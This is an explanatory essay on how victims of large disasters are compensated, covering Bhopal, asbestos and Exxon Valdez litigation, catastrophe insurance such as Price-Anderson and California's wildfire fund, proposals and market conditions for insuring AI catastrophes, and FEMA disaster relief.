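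In 1985 India gave its government the exclusive right to represent the victims of the Bhopal gas leak. The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023) recounts what followed. An American judge dismissed the claims in New York in June 1986, partly because the witnesses and evidence were in India. The government then sued in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. In February 1989, before any trial, Union Carbide settled all claims for $470 million, about 14 percent of what the government had sought.

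There were reasons to accept the settlement. Thousands of destitute people needed money quickly, and the settlement paid 7.5 billion rupees, while Union Carbide's assets in India were worth only about 1 billion. India would have had to enforce any larger judgment in American courts, which might have refused because Indian law imposed a harsher form of liability than American law.

The settlement was based on estimates of about 3,000 deaths, 20,000 temporary disabilities and 50,000 minor injuries. The government later counted 5,295 deaths, 35,455 temporary disabilities and 527,894 minor injuries. In 2010 it asked the court to increase the amount without reopening the settlement, and in March 2023 the court refused. The judges held that they could set a settlement aside for fraud, which the government had not alleged, but could not increase it. They also noted that in 1991 the court had made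 the government responsible for any shortfall and told it to buy medical insurance for about 100,000 people who might fall ill later. The government never bought the insurance, which the judges called "gross negligence". Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow* reports that the decision all but ended compensation claims against Dow, which had acquired Union Carbide in 2001.

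People still dispute whether the victims received enough. Interest and a stronger dollar enlarged the fund, which paid out over 30 billion rupees in two rounds. The Supreme Court of India thought this was sufficient. Broughton puts the average payment to families of the dead at $2,200. He adds that at the rates American courts were awarding people with asbestosis, a lung disease, the bill would have exceeded the $10 billion that Union Carbide was worth and insured for. Groups that joined the case argued for another $8.1 billion, according to The Open University's *Bhopal 2023*.

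Union Carbide's shares rose 7 percent when it announced the settlement. Investors had evidently feared a larger bill, so the threat of liability was real, though smaller than it would have been for a similar leak in the United States. Broughton reports that safety at Bhopal was far below the standard at the sister plant in West Virginia, as the theory predicts, but a comparison of two plants is weak evidence. Other differences could also explain the gap, since the Bhopal plant was losing money and up for sale, and local officials were reluctant to burden a large employer.

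### Asbestos

Asbestos usually causes illness decades after exposure. By then a worker may have handled the products of many companies, and a smoker with lung cancer may not be able to show that asbestos was to blame. American victims still began winning many cases in the 1970s. In 1982 their suits drove Johns-Manville, the country's largest asbestos producer, into bankruptcy.

Companies that went bankrupt set up trusts to pay current and future victims. The Manville trust opened in 1988 and soon ran short of money. From 1995 it paid 10 percent of what it judged each claim to be worth, and from 2001 it paid 5 percent. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, counted about 60 such trusts, which had paid $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims. A 2010 survey by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found a median payment of 25 percent of a claim's value.

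Legal costs also took much of the money. RAND estimated in 2005 that companies and their insurers had spent $70 billion on asbestos claims by the end of 2002, of which victims kept about 42 percent. The public paid for the courts, and Weinstein cites an estimate that federal courts spent $10.1 million on asbestos cases in the 1984 fiscal year.

Asbestos victims could win their claims, but often too late to collect in full. The delay also weakened deterrence, since many of the managers who had decided to keep selling asbestos had retired or died before their companies had to pay.

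### Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The ship was clearly Exxon's, and Exxon could pay. The company spent about $2.1 billion on the clean-up and agreed to pay the federal and state governments at least $900 million for damage to the environment.

Private claims took much longer. In 1994 a jury awarded commercial fishermen $287 million in compensation and a wider group of some 32,000 people $5 billion in punitive damages. An appeals court eventually cut the punitive award to $2.5 billion. In June 2008, nineteen years after the spill, the United States Supreme Court reduced it to $507.5 million, ruling that it should not exceed the compensation for the harm. Each person's share was about $16,000, before interest and legal fees.

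The multiplier argument gives little support to the jury's $5 billion award. Exxon had almost no chance of hiding such a large oil spill, so there was little reason to increase damages to account for the chance of escaping suit. A larger award would need another justification, such as punishing recklessness or covering losses that the courts had left out.

About a year after the spill, Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues surveyed 599 people in 13 Alaskan communities and found that the most exposed were 3.6 times as likely as the unexposed to have an anxiety disorder and 2.9 times as likely to have post-traumatic stress disorder. The long court case may also have harmed residents. In 2004 the sociologists Steven Picou, Brent Marshall and Duane Gill reported that being a party to the lawsuit and finding it stressful were associated with greater psychological distress. People who sued had often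 lost more in the first place, so it is hard to say how much of this distress the litigation caused.

### What could repair these failures

Class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, can recover losses that are too small to sue over individually. In the leak that costs 100,000 households $300 each, one case could recover the whole $30 million. Class actions also save victims from proving the same facts repeatedly. But they work best when the victims are in similar situations, as after a single accident, and courts already handle those cases best. Weinstein describes how a trial court approved a nationwide class of women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and an appeals court then rejected it because the women's injuries differed too much. The United States Supreme Court rejected a huge class settlement of asbestos claims in 1997 for similar reasons.

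Proportional liability addresses uncertainty about what caused an illness. In the example of the chemical that raises the number of cancers from 100 to 150, the company would pay a third of each patient's losses. In total it would pay for 50 cancers, the number it caused, so it would have the right incentive to take care. But the 50 patients it had harmed would get only a third of their losses, and the other 100 would receive money for illnesses it had not caused.

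Some scholars defend the 50 percent rule by arguing that it keeps courts' errors small. Ben-Shahar illustrates David Kaye's version of this argument with a $100 loss that a defendant has a 40 percent chance of having caused. If the court orders no payment, the expected error is 40 percent of $100, or $40. If it orders $40, the defendant pays $60 too little if it caused the loss and $40 too much if it didn't, so the expected error is $48. This is a reasonable argument about fairness in a single case, but it ignores what happens when the same company escapes liability every time, which matters more for preventing disasters. However, proportional liability costs more to run, because more victims can sue and courts have to estimate exact probabilities.

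When victims know which product injured them but not who made it, market-share liability holds manufacturers liable in proportion to their sales. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a woman injured by DES to recover on this basis. The rule keeps a manufacturer with 40 percent of sales from escaping liability, but it can leave each producer with too little reason to make its product safer. If a producer with 40 percent of the market could spend $50 million to prevent $100 million of expected harm, it would save only $40 million in liability and its competitors would save the other $60 million, so it would not take the precaution. Sales are also a poor measure of responsibility when some versions of a product are more dangerous than others, as with asbestos.

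Another proposal would let people sue for the risk of harm as soon as they learn of a dangerous exposure. The case could then be brought while the company could still pay and the evidence was fresh. But courts would face many more claims, and many people might not bother to sue because each claim would be worth only a fraction of the possible harm.

No-fault funds can help more victims than any of these changes to lawsuits, if their rules do not require proof of who caused each illness. In 1990 Congress created one for people who had lived downwind of the nuclear tests. It paid $50,000 to those who developed certain cancers. They did not have to prove that fallout was responsible or overcome the government's immunity from lawsuits. Under the American scheme for nuclear power accidents, Rabin notes, victims do not have to show negligence but must still prove that the accident caused their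 own injuries.

A fund's effect on deterrence depends on who pays for it. Taxpayers financed the payments to people near the nuclear tests, decades after the officials responsible had made their decisions. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe the federal fund for cleaning up hazardous waste, which drew much of its money from a tax on petroleum and chemicals. A company that stored its waste safely paid the same rate as one that did not. A levy based on each company's own risk would give it a better reason to take care, but someone would have to measure that risk before any harm occurred.

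## Insurance when many losses come at once

Governments often require people who might cause harm they couldn't pay for to buy insurance, as most countries do with drivers. But the insurer must also be able to pay, which depends largely on whether its customers' losses come one at a time or all together.

### How pooling works

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000 in a year. The expected loss per shop is $10. The standard deviation, σ, which measures how far losses typically stray from that figure, is about $100. What matters to the insurer is the average loss across all its policies. If it has n policies, and the losses on any two have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always move together), the variance of the average loss is

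σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The formula comes from adding the n variances, each σ², and the n(n−1) covariances between pairs of policies, each ρσ², and dividing the total by n².

If the losses are unrelated, the standard deviation of the average is $1. The insurer expects to pay out $100,000 a year, and a reserve of another $30,000 would cover a year three standard deviations worse than expected. If ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation is about $32, roughly what it would be for ten shops with unrelated losses, and the insurer needs a reserve of about $950,000 for the same margin of safety. Signing up more shops would hardly reduce the risk per policy, because only the second term in the brackets shrinks as n grows.

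Even that reserve may be too small. When losses are correlated, many quiet years are often followed by a ruinous one, and a reserve of three standard deviations then gives less protection than usual.

Insurers can pass some of this risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. A reinsurer can cover both hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan because the two are unrelated. It gains much less from spreading its business around the world if customers everywhere rely on the same faulty product.

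### Missing data, limited capital and unclear responsibility

Insurers usually set premiums from records of past losses, but there are few such records for rare disasters. In the running example, a precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. A plant that takes the precaution has a 37 percent chance of going 100 years without an accident, and one that skips it still has a 13 percent chance. So an insurer could watch a plant for a century and still not know which premium to charge.

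An insurer needs enough capital to pay claims in the worst case, and investors expect a return on that money even in years with few claims. The premium for a rare catastrophe may therefore be much higher than the expected loss. If it is unclear who would be liable, the insurer also cannot tell which of its customers would face claims.

AI raises all of these difficulties. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study by Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen. He thinks insurers can cover operational errors with clear causes and limited losses. He considers it much harder to insure failures that hit many organisations at once, losses with unclear responsibility, and extreme scenarios with little history. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, also identifies very large possible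 losses and insurers' poor information about their customers as obstacles to insuring generative AI.

### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed the problem of finding enough capital to cover nuclear accidents. It caps the industry's liability for an accident and requires reactor owners to arrange cover up to the cap. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) lists the current amounts.

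| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurers, funded by yearly premiums | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | The same owners, up to $7.9 million more per reactor | $750 million |
| Damage above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress chooses | Not fixed |

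Retrospective premiums are payments that owners make only after an accident somewhere in the industry has used up the private insurance. This means nobody has to keep $15 billion idle, but victims may have to wait for the money. The law limits the payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Above the cap, the law commits Congress to consider further compensation under special procedures but does not specify a source of funding.

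No accident has yet gone beyond the first layer. The largest test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, when $140 million of private cover was available. According to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom returned what they had not spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, though the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. This is good evidence that the scheme can pay quickly after a small accident, but its ability to collect the $15 billion is untested.

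The scheme does less to deter accidents, because after one, every owner pays the same retrospective premium per reactor, whether or not its reactor caused the damage. A company with one reactor would pay at most about $166 million of a $16 billion bill. It would also lose an expensive plant and perhaps its licence, which may well worry its managers more than the premium does.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

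Critics of Price-Anderson call its cap on liability an unjustified subsidy, because it spares the industry the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Supporters say that it gives victims an assured source of money, perhaps sooner than ordinary lawsuits would, and that it has cost taxpayers little.

The size of any subsidy depends on how likely a very large accident is. Suppose an accident at one reactor did $90 billion of harm, roughly what the Congressional Research Service says the Fukushima disaster has exceeded. About $74 billion would lie above the cap. If the chance of such an accident were one in 100,000 per reactor each year, the uninsured part would be worth about $740,000 a year. At one in 10,000 it would be worth $7.4 million. The average premium for the private layer at a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million, so the subsidy might be smaller than that premium or several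 times larger. (Fukushima itself involved three reactors, for which the American limit would be $47.8 billion.)

Few utilities could pay $16.3 billion on their own, so without the law most of a larger loss would fall on victims or taxpayers anyway. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends caps in general on this ground, arguing that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so victims are better off with compulsory insurance and a cap set well above those assets. That seems right about compensation, but the critics are also right that the industry does not pay for the full risk it creates. As a result, reactors that would not be worth building at full cost may get built.

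The subsidy is clearer for small reactors. Those under 100 megawatts are not part of the retrospective scheme and carry no more than $74 million of insurance. The federal government pays for damage above that, up to a total of $560 million.

### California's wildfire fund

Electric utilities in California face a more recent version of the same problem. Under state law they are generally strictly liable for property damage from fires their equipment starts. In January 2019 PG&E, which supplies much of northern California, filed for bankruptcy protection with potential liabilities of more than $30 billion from fires in 2017 and 2018. The worst of these, the Camp Fire, killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. Such losses are strongly correlated, because the same dry wind can bring down power lines in several places and then drive each fire through thousands of homes.

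PG&E's bankruptcy plan set up a $13.5 billion trust for victims of fires the company had caused, and funded half of it with its own shares. How much the victims received therefore depended partly on PG&E's share price.

In July 2019 California created a fund of about $21 billion for later fires. Shareholders of the state's three big private utilities were to contribute roughly half, and the utilities' customers the other half. A utility covers about the first $1 billion of a year's claims, mainly through insurance, and the fund pays the rest. If regulators find that the utility acted imprudently, it must repay the fund, up to a limit based on the value of its transmission and distribution business. That limit normally applies only if the utility holds a current safety certificate from the state.

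A utility's own conduct therefore affects what it pays, unlike the retrospective premiums under Price-Anderson, which don't depend on conduct. California also started collecting money before the next disaster. But its pool has three large companies, all in one state with one fire season, whereas Price-Anderson draws on 95 reactors across the country. Customers also pay whether or not their utility was careful.

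The fund's main test came in January 2025, when the Eaton fire killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings in and around Altadena, near Los Angeles. Southern California Edison said that its equipment may have started the fire. Within months, state officials were warning that the claims could use up the whole fund, which was supposed to last for many years. In September 2025 California passed a law to raise another $18 billion for later fires, again split between shareholders and customers.

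### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can also change how often disasters happen. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance reduces harm overall. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, leave part of each loss with the customer, inspect customers' operations, or refuse to cover companies that ignore safety standards. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard it creates.

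The effect of insurance on safety also depends on how careful companies would be without it. In the running example, suppose an insurer covers the whole loss but its inspections are poor, so a company that takes the $50 million precaution saves only $30 million in premiums. A company with $10 billion in assets would take the precaution if uninsured but not if insured. A company with $1 billion would skip it either way. If better inspections raised the saving to $60 million, both companies would take the precaution when insured, but only the smaller one would be more careful than it would be without insurance.

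Trout reaches a similar but more general conclusion. Insurance can help most where something already makes companies careless, such as an inability to pay for the harm, a race with competitors or overconfident founders. It can help less with small risks or with accidents that hurt a company's own customers, because companies that hurt their customers tend to lose them. Insurance is therefore most promising for catastrophes that harm outsiders.

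Insurers may not use that room. Trout collects examples of insurers that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Competition can make this worse, because an insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals, and one that insists on costly precautions may lose customers to a laxer insurer.

Nuclear insurance mostly avoids these problems. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells liability cover to reactors, inspects plants and shares its recommendations with their owners. A second insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island. In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout describes how the institute once got a utility's top executives dismissed by taking its ignored warnings to the company's board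 and the NRC.

It is hard to know how much credit the insurers deserve for this, because the NRC was inspecting the same reactors and could shut them down. Operators may have heeded the institute's warnings mainly for that reason.

For AI, Trout recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. The law would require a few leading developers to buy cover from it for catastrophic risks. They could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because no money would then leave the company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he states that it did not fund the research.

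The proposal deals well with underpricing and the problem of shared research, but less well with correlated losses. Even if the losses of five developers were unrelated, pooling them would reduce the standard deviation of the average loss only to about 45 percent of one developer's. The reduction would be smaller if the developers used similar methods and safeguards. A mutual of this kind might inspect its members well and still be unable to pay for the worst accident.

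### Government as insurer of last resort

Governments have sometimes helped cover risks that private insurers would not. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the largest losses with them. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a public scheme for AI disasters too large for private insurers. Any developer that trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability.

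The fee is supposed to reflect the risk. To estimate that risk, the government would regularly survey independent experts and the developers themselves, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30 percent say that a disaster is likely but people had predicted only 15 percent would, those who gave that answer earn more. In theory, a person who expects most others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too.

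Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, because a higher estimate means a higher fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee and making sure that most respondents have no stake in the result.

The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would add more to projects that many developers support. Under the usual formula, if four developers each gave $1 million to a project, its total funding would be $16 million, while a project that received $4 million from a single developer would get no public money.

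The main objection is moral hazard, which past public schemes have done little to correct. Trout himself points out that the government once charged nuclear plants for indemnity at a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output. An owner could lower the fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running the plant more safely.

He replies that governments already carry this risk, because they cannot credibly rule out a rescue, so it is better to charge developers for it. This is a strong argument for charging a fee, but it does not show that the fee would make developers more careful. For that, the fee would have to fall when a developer takes precautions. Basing it only on computing power would repeat the mistake made with the nuclear plants.

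The survey might help because its respondents would include the people who know most about a developer's precautions. But the method rewards answers that are surprisingly common, and there is no record of past AI disasters to check those answers against. Trout also accepts that no government could pay for a disaster that threatened humanity's survival. For a risk of that size, the scheme would work only as a tax.

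### The market for AI insurance in late 2026

Private insurers have begun to limit what they will cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American business insurers use, issued optional clauses that let an insurer exclude harm from generative AI. According to the National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, the broadest clause removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI from general liability policies.

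Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state records that counted 2,369 such exclusions filed across 49 states by mid-2026. But a filing only gives an insurer the option to use the exclusion, and the same article describes actual use so far as limited. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that the insurer AIG told a regulator it had no plans to apply its exclusion immediately.

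Specialised cover exists but is small. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relays a 2025 report, based on unnamed sources, that the AI developer OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover. For comparison, Trout's 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent suggests that raising a liability cap could keep making developers more careful until the cap reached about $200 billion.

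In its 2026 prospectus for selling shares to the public, the AI developer Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to insure a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so this warning is not a forecast. But insurance has already failed to fully cover one large Anthropic expense, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

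Many of the most striking claims come from people who sell insurance. An executive at the broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but not thousands of claims from a single faulty model. Another broker, Gallagher Re, warns of simultaneous losses across industries and countries (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). A report by AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI put the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion and found that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI is in ordinary policies that do not mention AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) adds that some in the industry think such warnings are overblown and help to sell new products.

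Researchers with less commercial interest in the question support part of this account. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer-reviewed study of incidents, lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings, finds a fragmented market and identifies five ways AI could cause losses to build up across different kinds of insurance. Eling also concludes that one failure could hit many firms, because many depend on the same models. But most of the incidents RAND examined involved misinformation, and most of the lawsuits concerned intellectual property. Eling found that reported cases were growing by 30 to 62 percent a year, depending on the database, and he warns against treating these figures as estimates of losses. The case that AI losses could be correlated is therefore fairly strong, but the $100 billion figure is still a guess about an event that has not happened.

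Some people in the industry want the American government to take on part of the risk. A proposal for cyberattacks shows how this might work. The terrorism insurance law lapses in 2027 unless Congress renews it, and Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, wants Congress to add cover for catastrophic cyberattacks. Under the plan, described in SC Media's *Renewed terrorism insurance law should include federal cyber insurance backstop*, the government would share losses above a threshold, up to a total limit, and could recover some of the money afterwards. Insurers would have to share their data on losses.

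A similar scheme for AI would make insurance easier to buy, and the shared data would help insurers set prices. It would also benefit the insurers and developers asking for it, because taxpayers would bear the largest losses. Developers would have little more reason to prevent those losses than they have now, unless they paid a fee that reflected their own precautions.

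## What disaster relief restores and what it encourages

When disaster victims can't collect from whoever caused the harm or from an insurer, they usually turn to the government. Public relief doesn't require them to show that anyone was at fault, so it avoids most of the problems that defeat lawsuits. But it usually replaces only a small part of what they lost, and people who expect it may prepare less. Most of the evidence on relief comes from American floods and storms.

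### From declaration to household grant

In the United States, a governor seeks federal relief by asking the president to declare a major disaster under the Stafford Act, the main federal relief law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assesses the request. Rabin divides the aid that can follow into public assistance, which pays state and local governments to rebuild, and individual assistance, which helps households. Over about a decade, FEMA spent $52.3 billion on public assistance and $12.7 billion on its main programme for households, according to Axios' *Where FEMA's direct relief money is going* (2024). Aid can follow human-caused disasters as well as natural ones, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Disaster Assistance* (2025) explains, so a town might qualify after a chemical explosion.

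FEMA helps households only with needs that insurance and other sources leave unmet. For disasters declared from October 2026, a household can receive up to $46,400 for housing and up to $46,400 for other needs, such as medical bills or lost belongings, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026), which summarises the federal notices. Households may also have federal flood insurance or qualify for a federal disaster loan.

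| Source of money | Average payment | Maximum | Does the household repay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA grant | $3,446 (2002–2024) | $46,400 for housing and $46,400 for other needs | Not usually |
| Federal flood insurance | $52,000 (2019–2023) | $250,000 for the building and $100,000 for belongings | No |
| Federal disaster loan | Varies | $500,000 for the home and $100,000 for belongings | Yes |

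FEMA's advice to insurance agents, *What your clients need to know about disaster assistance and flood insurance*, describes the aim of its aid as making a home "safe, sanitary, and fit to occupy". FEMA doesn't try to restore what people had. The average flood insurance payment, given in FEMA's *Recovering Financially After a Flood* (2025), is fifteen times the average grant, given in the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Individual Assistance Grants for Disaster Survivors* (2025), which covers 9.6 million recipients. The comparison is rough, because many grants go to households with minor damage or with insurance that covered the rest. About 11 percent of those who received aid under the rules in force since 2018 reached the housing maximum.

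Many people who apply for disaster aid receive nothing. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, a 2026 report from Congress's audit office, covers Hurricanes Helene and Milton, the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires and the July 2025 floods in Texas. FEMA received about 2.9 million applications after these disasters and paid 1.2 million of them, or 40 percent, with an average payment of about $2,800. The share of applications paid ranged from 13 percent after the Los Angeles fires to 54 percent after Helene.

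Even homeowners with insurance and federal aid can be unable to rebuild after a disaster. Scripps News' *Couple had full insurance and FEMA aid, but still can't rebuild* describes two Floridians who lost their home in the 2024 hurricanes. Their flood policy paid its $250,000 maximum, but their mortgage lender held back $200,000 of it. They got a $33,000 FEMA grant on their fourth appeal, then learned that they would have to repay it before they could take a federal loan. Their lot was still empty nearly two years after the storms.

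### Faster than a lawsuit

Relief can reach people much sooner than damages do. Storms began hitting Indiana on August 11, 2026, and the federal disaster declaration followed on August 25, according to the Chicago Crusader's *Less Than One Week Remains to Apply for FEMA Disaster Assistance* (2026). By September 18, less than six weeks after the first storm, more than 22,600 households had received $92.1 million, according to the same newspaper's *FEMA Disaster Assistance Tops $92 Million for Indiana Households* (2026). The victims at Bhopal waited more than four years just for a settlement, and the Alaskan fishermen waited nineteen years for a final ruling on punitive damages.

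People in Indiana did not have to prove that anyone was at fault for the storm to get federal aid, and the same would be true after a chemical leak. FEMA could pay for a family's temporary housing before anyone knew what had caused the leak. The family would still have to document its losses and tell FEMA what its insurer had paid or refused to pay.

But households can apply only after the president approves individual assistance, which can take months. Flooding began in Texas on July 12, 2026. The president approved public assistance on September 1, according to Fox 7 Austin's *FEMA refuses assistance to Texans hit by Hill Country flooding* (2026), but in October FEMA refused aid for households. Texas appealed, and by November 2, more than three months after the flooding began, the president had approved household aid in 20 counties, as Texas Public Radio's *Additional federal disaster assistance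 available in Texas following the summer’s severe weather* (2026) reports.

Somebody who proves a tort claim has a right to damages, but a governor can only ask for disaster relief, which leaves room for politics. Money Talks News' *When Trump’s FEMA Says No to Disaster Aid* (2026) cites a count by Politico's E&E News of disaster requests in President Trump's second term, up to March 2026. He approved 23 percent of requests from states with a Democratic governor and two Democratic senators, and 89 percent from states that Republicans fully controlled. The White House denied that politics played any role. The gap is very wide, but the percentages don't account for how severe each disaster was, so they can't settle whether politics affected the decisions.

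### Who bears the rest of the loss

In the running example, an accident does $10 billion of harm. If that harm fell on 100,000 households, each would lose $100,000. Average FEMA grants to those households would total about $345 million, or just over 3 percent of the loss. Public assistance might rebuild their roads and schools, and some households could borrow, but a loan only spreads the cost over time.

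Taxpayers pay for the grants. If the company at fault has $1 billion in assets, it loses that $1 billion whether or not its victims receive relief, so the grants needn't change how careful it is. The company has less reason to be careful if relief replaces lawsuits or rescues the company itself, as state support rescued Tokyo Electric after Fukushima. Relief may also discourage some lawsuits, because FEMA generally cannot pay for a loss that someone else has covered. A household that later wins damages for the same loss may have to repay its grant, so it has that much less to gain from suing.

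Relief also depends on help from places the disaster didn't reach. Texas pays about 2 percent of its $1.9 billion emergency response budget for 2027, and federal money covers the rest, according to Texas Public Radio's *FEMA won’t help Texans after July 2026 floods* (2026). This works because Texas is one of fifty states and the others rarely need help at the same time. If a disaster hit every state equally, the federal government could only tax the same people it was trying to help. An insurer with correlated losses faces the same problem, although the federal government covers a larger area and can borrow.

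Borrowing lets a government defer part of the cost, but it still has to find food, medicine and building materials to buy. When every country needed masks in early 2020, governments with money to spend couldn't buy enough because too few had been made. A disaster that damaged production around the world would therefore limit relief even if governments could still raise enough money.

Charity has similar limits, and donors may also lose interest. Kerr County, Texas, received many donations after floods killed more than 100 people there in July 2025. When the county flooded again a year later, it received less money and fewer volunteers. One community foundation gave $1.3 million to 947 households across the region, or nearly $1,400 each on average. People also tend to give less when humans cause a disaster.

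### Why Texas City waited eight years

When fertiliser exploded at Texas City in 1947, there was no standing programme of grants for households. The fertiliser came from a federal programme to help feed occupied countries after the Second World War, so victims sued the government, and a trial court found it negligent. The Supreme Court ruled against them by four votes to three in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953). The majority held that the government's exemption from liability for discretionary decisions covered the plans for making and shipping the fertiliser. The dissenters thought that the government should be liable for such carelessness, as a private manufacturer would be.

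Congress passed the special relief law in 1955 and eventually paid $17 million. That was at most 28 percent of the damage, based on the lowest estimate Weinstein gives, and less than 2 percent if the damage was $1 billion.

Relief after Texas City was therefore slow as well as partial, because the victims had to persuade Congress to help after losing in court. Indiana's households got money within weeks because Congress had already set up the rules and the agency. This gives a government a good reason to arrange relief before a technological disaster, even if it also relies on lawsuits. Arranging relief in advance is less useful as a deterrent. Taxpayers would have paid for Texas City whether the victims won in court or received relief, and it is unclear how much either payment would have worried the officials who planned the shipments.

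### September 11 and Hurricane Katrina

Congress was much more generous after the attacks of September 11, 2001, than after Hurricane Katrina four years later. *What Does Justice Require for the Victims of Katrina and September 11?* (Culhane, 2007) argues that Congress should have been more generous after Katrina than after September 11.

The September 11 fund paid just over $7 billion of public money. The largest award for a death was $7.1 million, and the largest for an injury was $8.6 million. The fund compensated people for economic losses such as lost earnings, as a successful lawsuit would, so the families of high earners could receive more. It deducted insurance payments from awards but not charitable gifts. Those who accepted the money gave up their right to sue.

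Katrina's victims got ordinary disaster relief, with housing grants of no more than $26,200. Yet Culhane concludes that the flooding of New Orleans was mainly the fault of a government agency, the Army Corps of Engineers, whose levees failed, while the government probably bore no substantial fault for the September 11 attacks. Residents sued over the levees and lost, as the Texas City plaintiffs had.

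Culhane distinguishes corrective justice, which concerns what a wrongdoer owes the person it harmed, from distributive justice, which concerns how a society shares its resources among everyone with a claim on them. In his view, the September 11 families had only a distributive claim on the government, which ordinary FEMA aid would have met, while Katrina's victims also had a corrective claim. But because the government's money comes from the public, who did nothing wrong, he recommends giving Katrina's victims something between ordinary FEMA aid and full tort damages, which officials could adjust as people's needs changed.

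One objection is that claimants gave up possible suits against the airlines in exchange for payment from the September 11 fund. Culhane replies that Congress wanted to rescue the airline industry. If he is right, the fund is a weaker precedent for technological disasters than it looks, because it compensated victims generously while removing the possible liability of companies that might have been at fault.

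The number of victims may also explain some of the difference. Katrina killed more than 1,800 people and displaced over a million. Dividing the $7 billion September 11 fund among a million people would have given them about $7,000 each. A government can afford to compensate a few thousand families as though they had won in court, but it could not do the same for millions of victims.

### The promise not to help

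Relief can also encourage people to take risks. In a 1975 essay, the economist James Buchanan called this problem the Samaritan's dilemma. A charitable person, the Samaritan, can help or refuse, and the potential recipient can work or do nothing. The Samaritan would most like to help someone who works, but would rather help an idle person than watch them suffer. The recipient knows this and so has less reason to work. Threatening to refuse help would change that only if the recipient believed the threat, and carrying it out would hurt the Samaritan too.

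Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, applied similar reasoning to government policy. In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain. The government could announce that it would never build dams and levees there. But once enough people have moved in, protecting them is worth the cost, so the government builds the levees. People expect this, so they build there despite the announcement.

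Disaster relief can encourage people to take risks that cost society more than they are worth. Suppose a house on a flood plain is worth $20,000 more to a family than the same house on higher ground, because of the view. There is a 10 percent chance that a flood will do $300,000 of damage while the family lives there, so the expected loss is $30,000. Without relief, the family builds on higher ground. If it expects the government to cover half of any damage, its own expected loss falls to $15,000 and it builds on the flood plain, at a net cost to society of $10,000. The government would do better to rule out relief beforehand. After a flood, though, refusing to help would leave the family homeless and couldn't change where it built.

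Actual American grants are too small to persuade the family to build. The average grant would lower its expected loss by only about $345. Even both maximum grants, totaling $92,800, would leave an expected loss of $20,720, slightly more than the view is worth. Levees may have a much larger effect. If the family expected a levee that would halve the chance of a flood, it would build.

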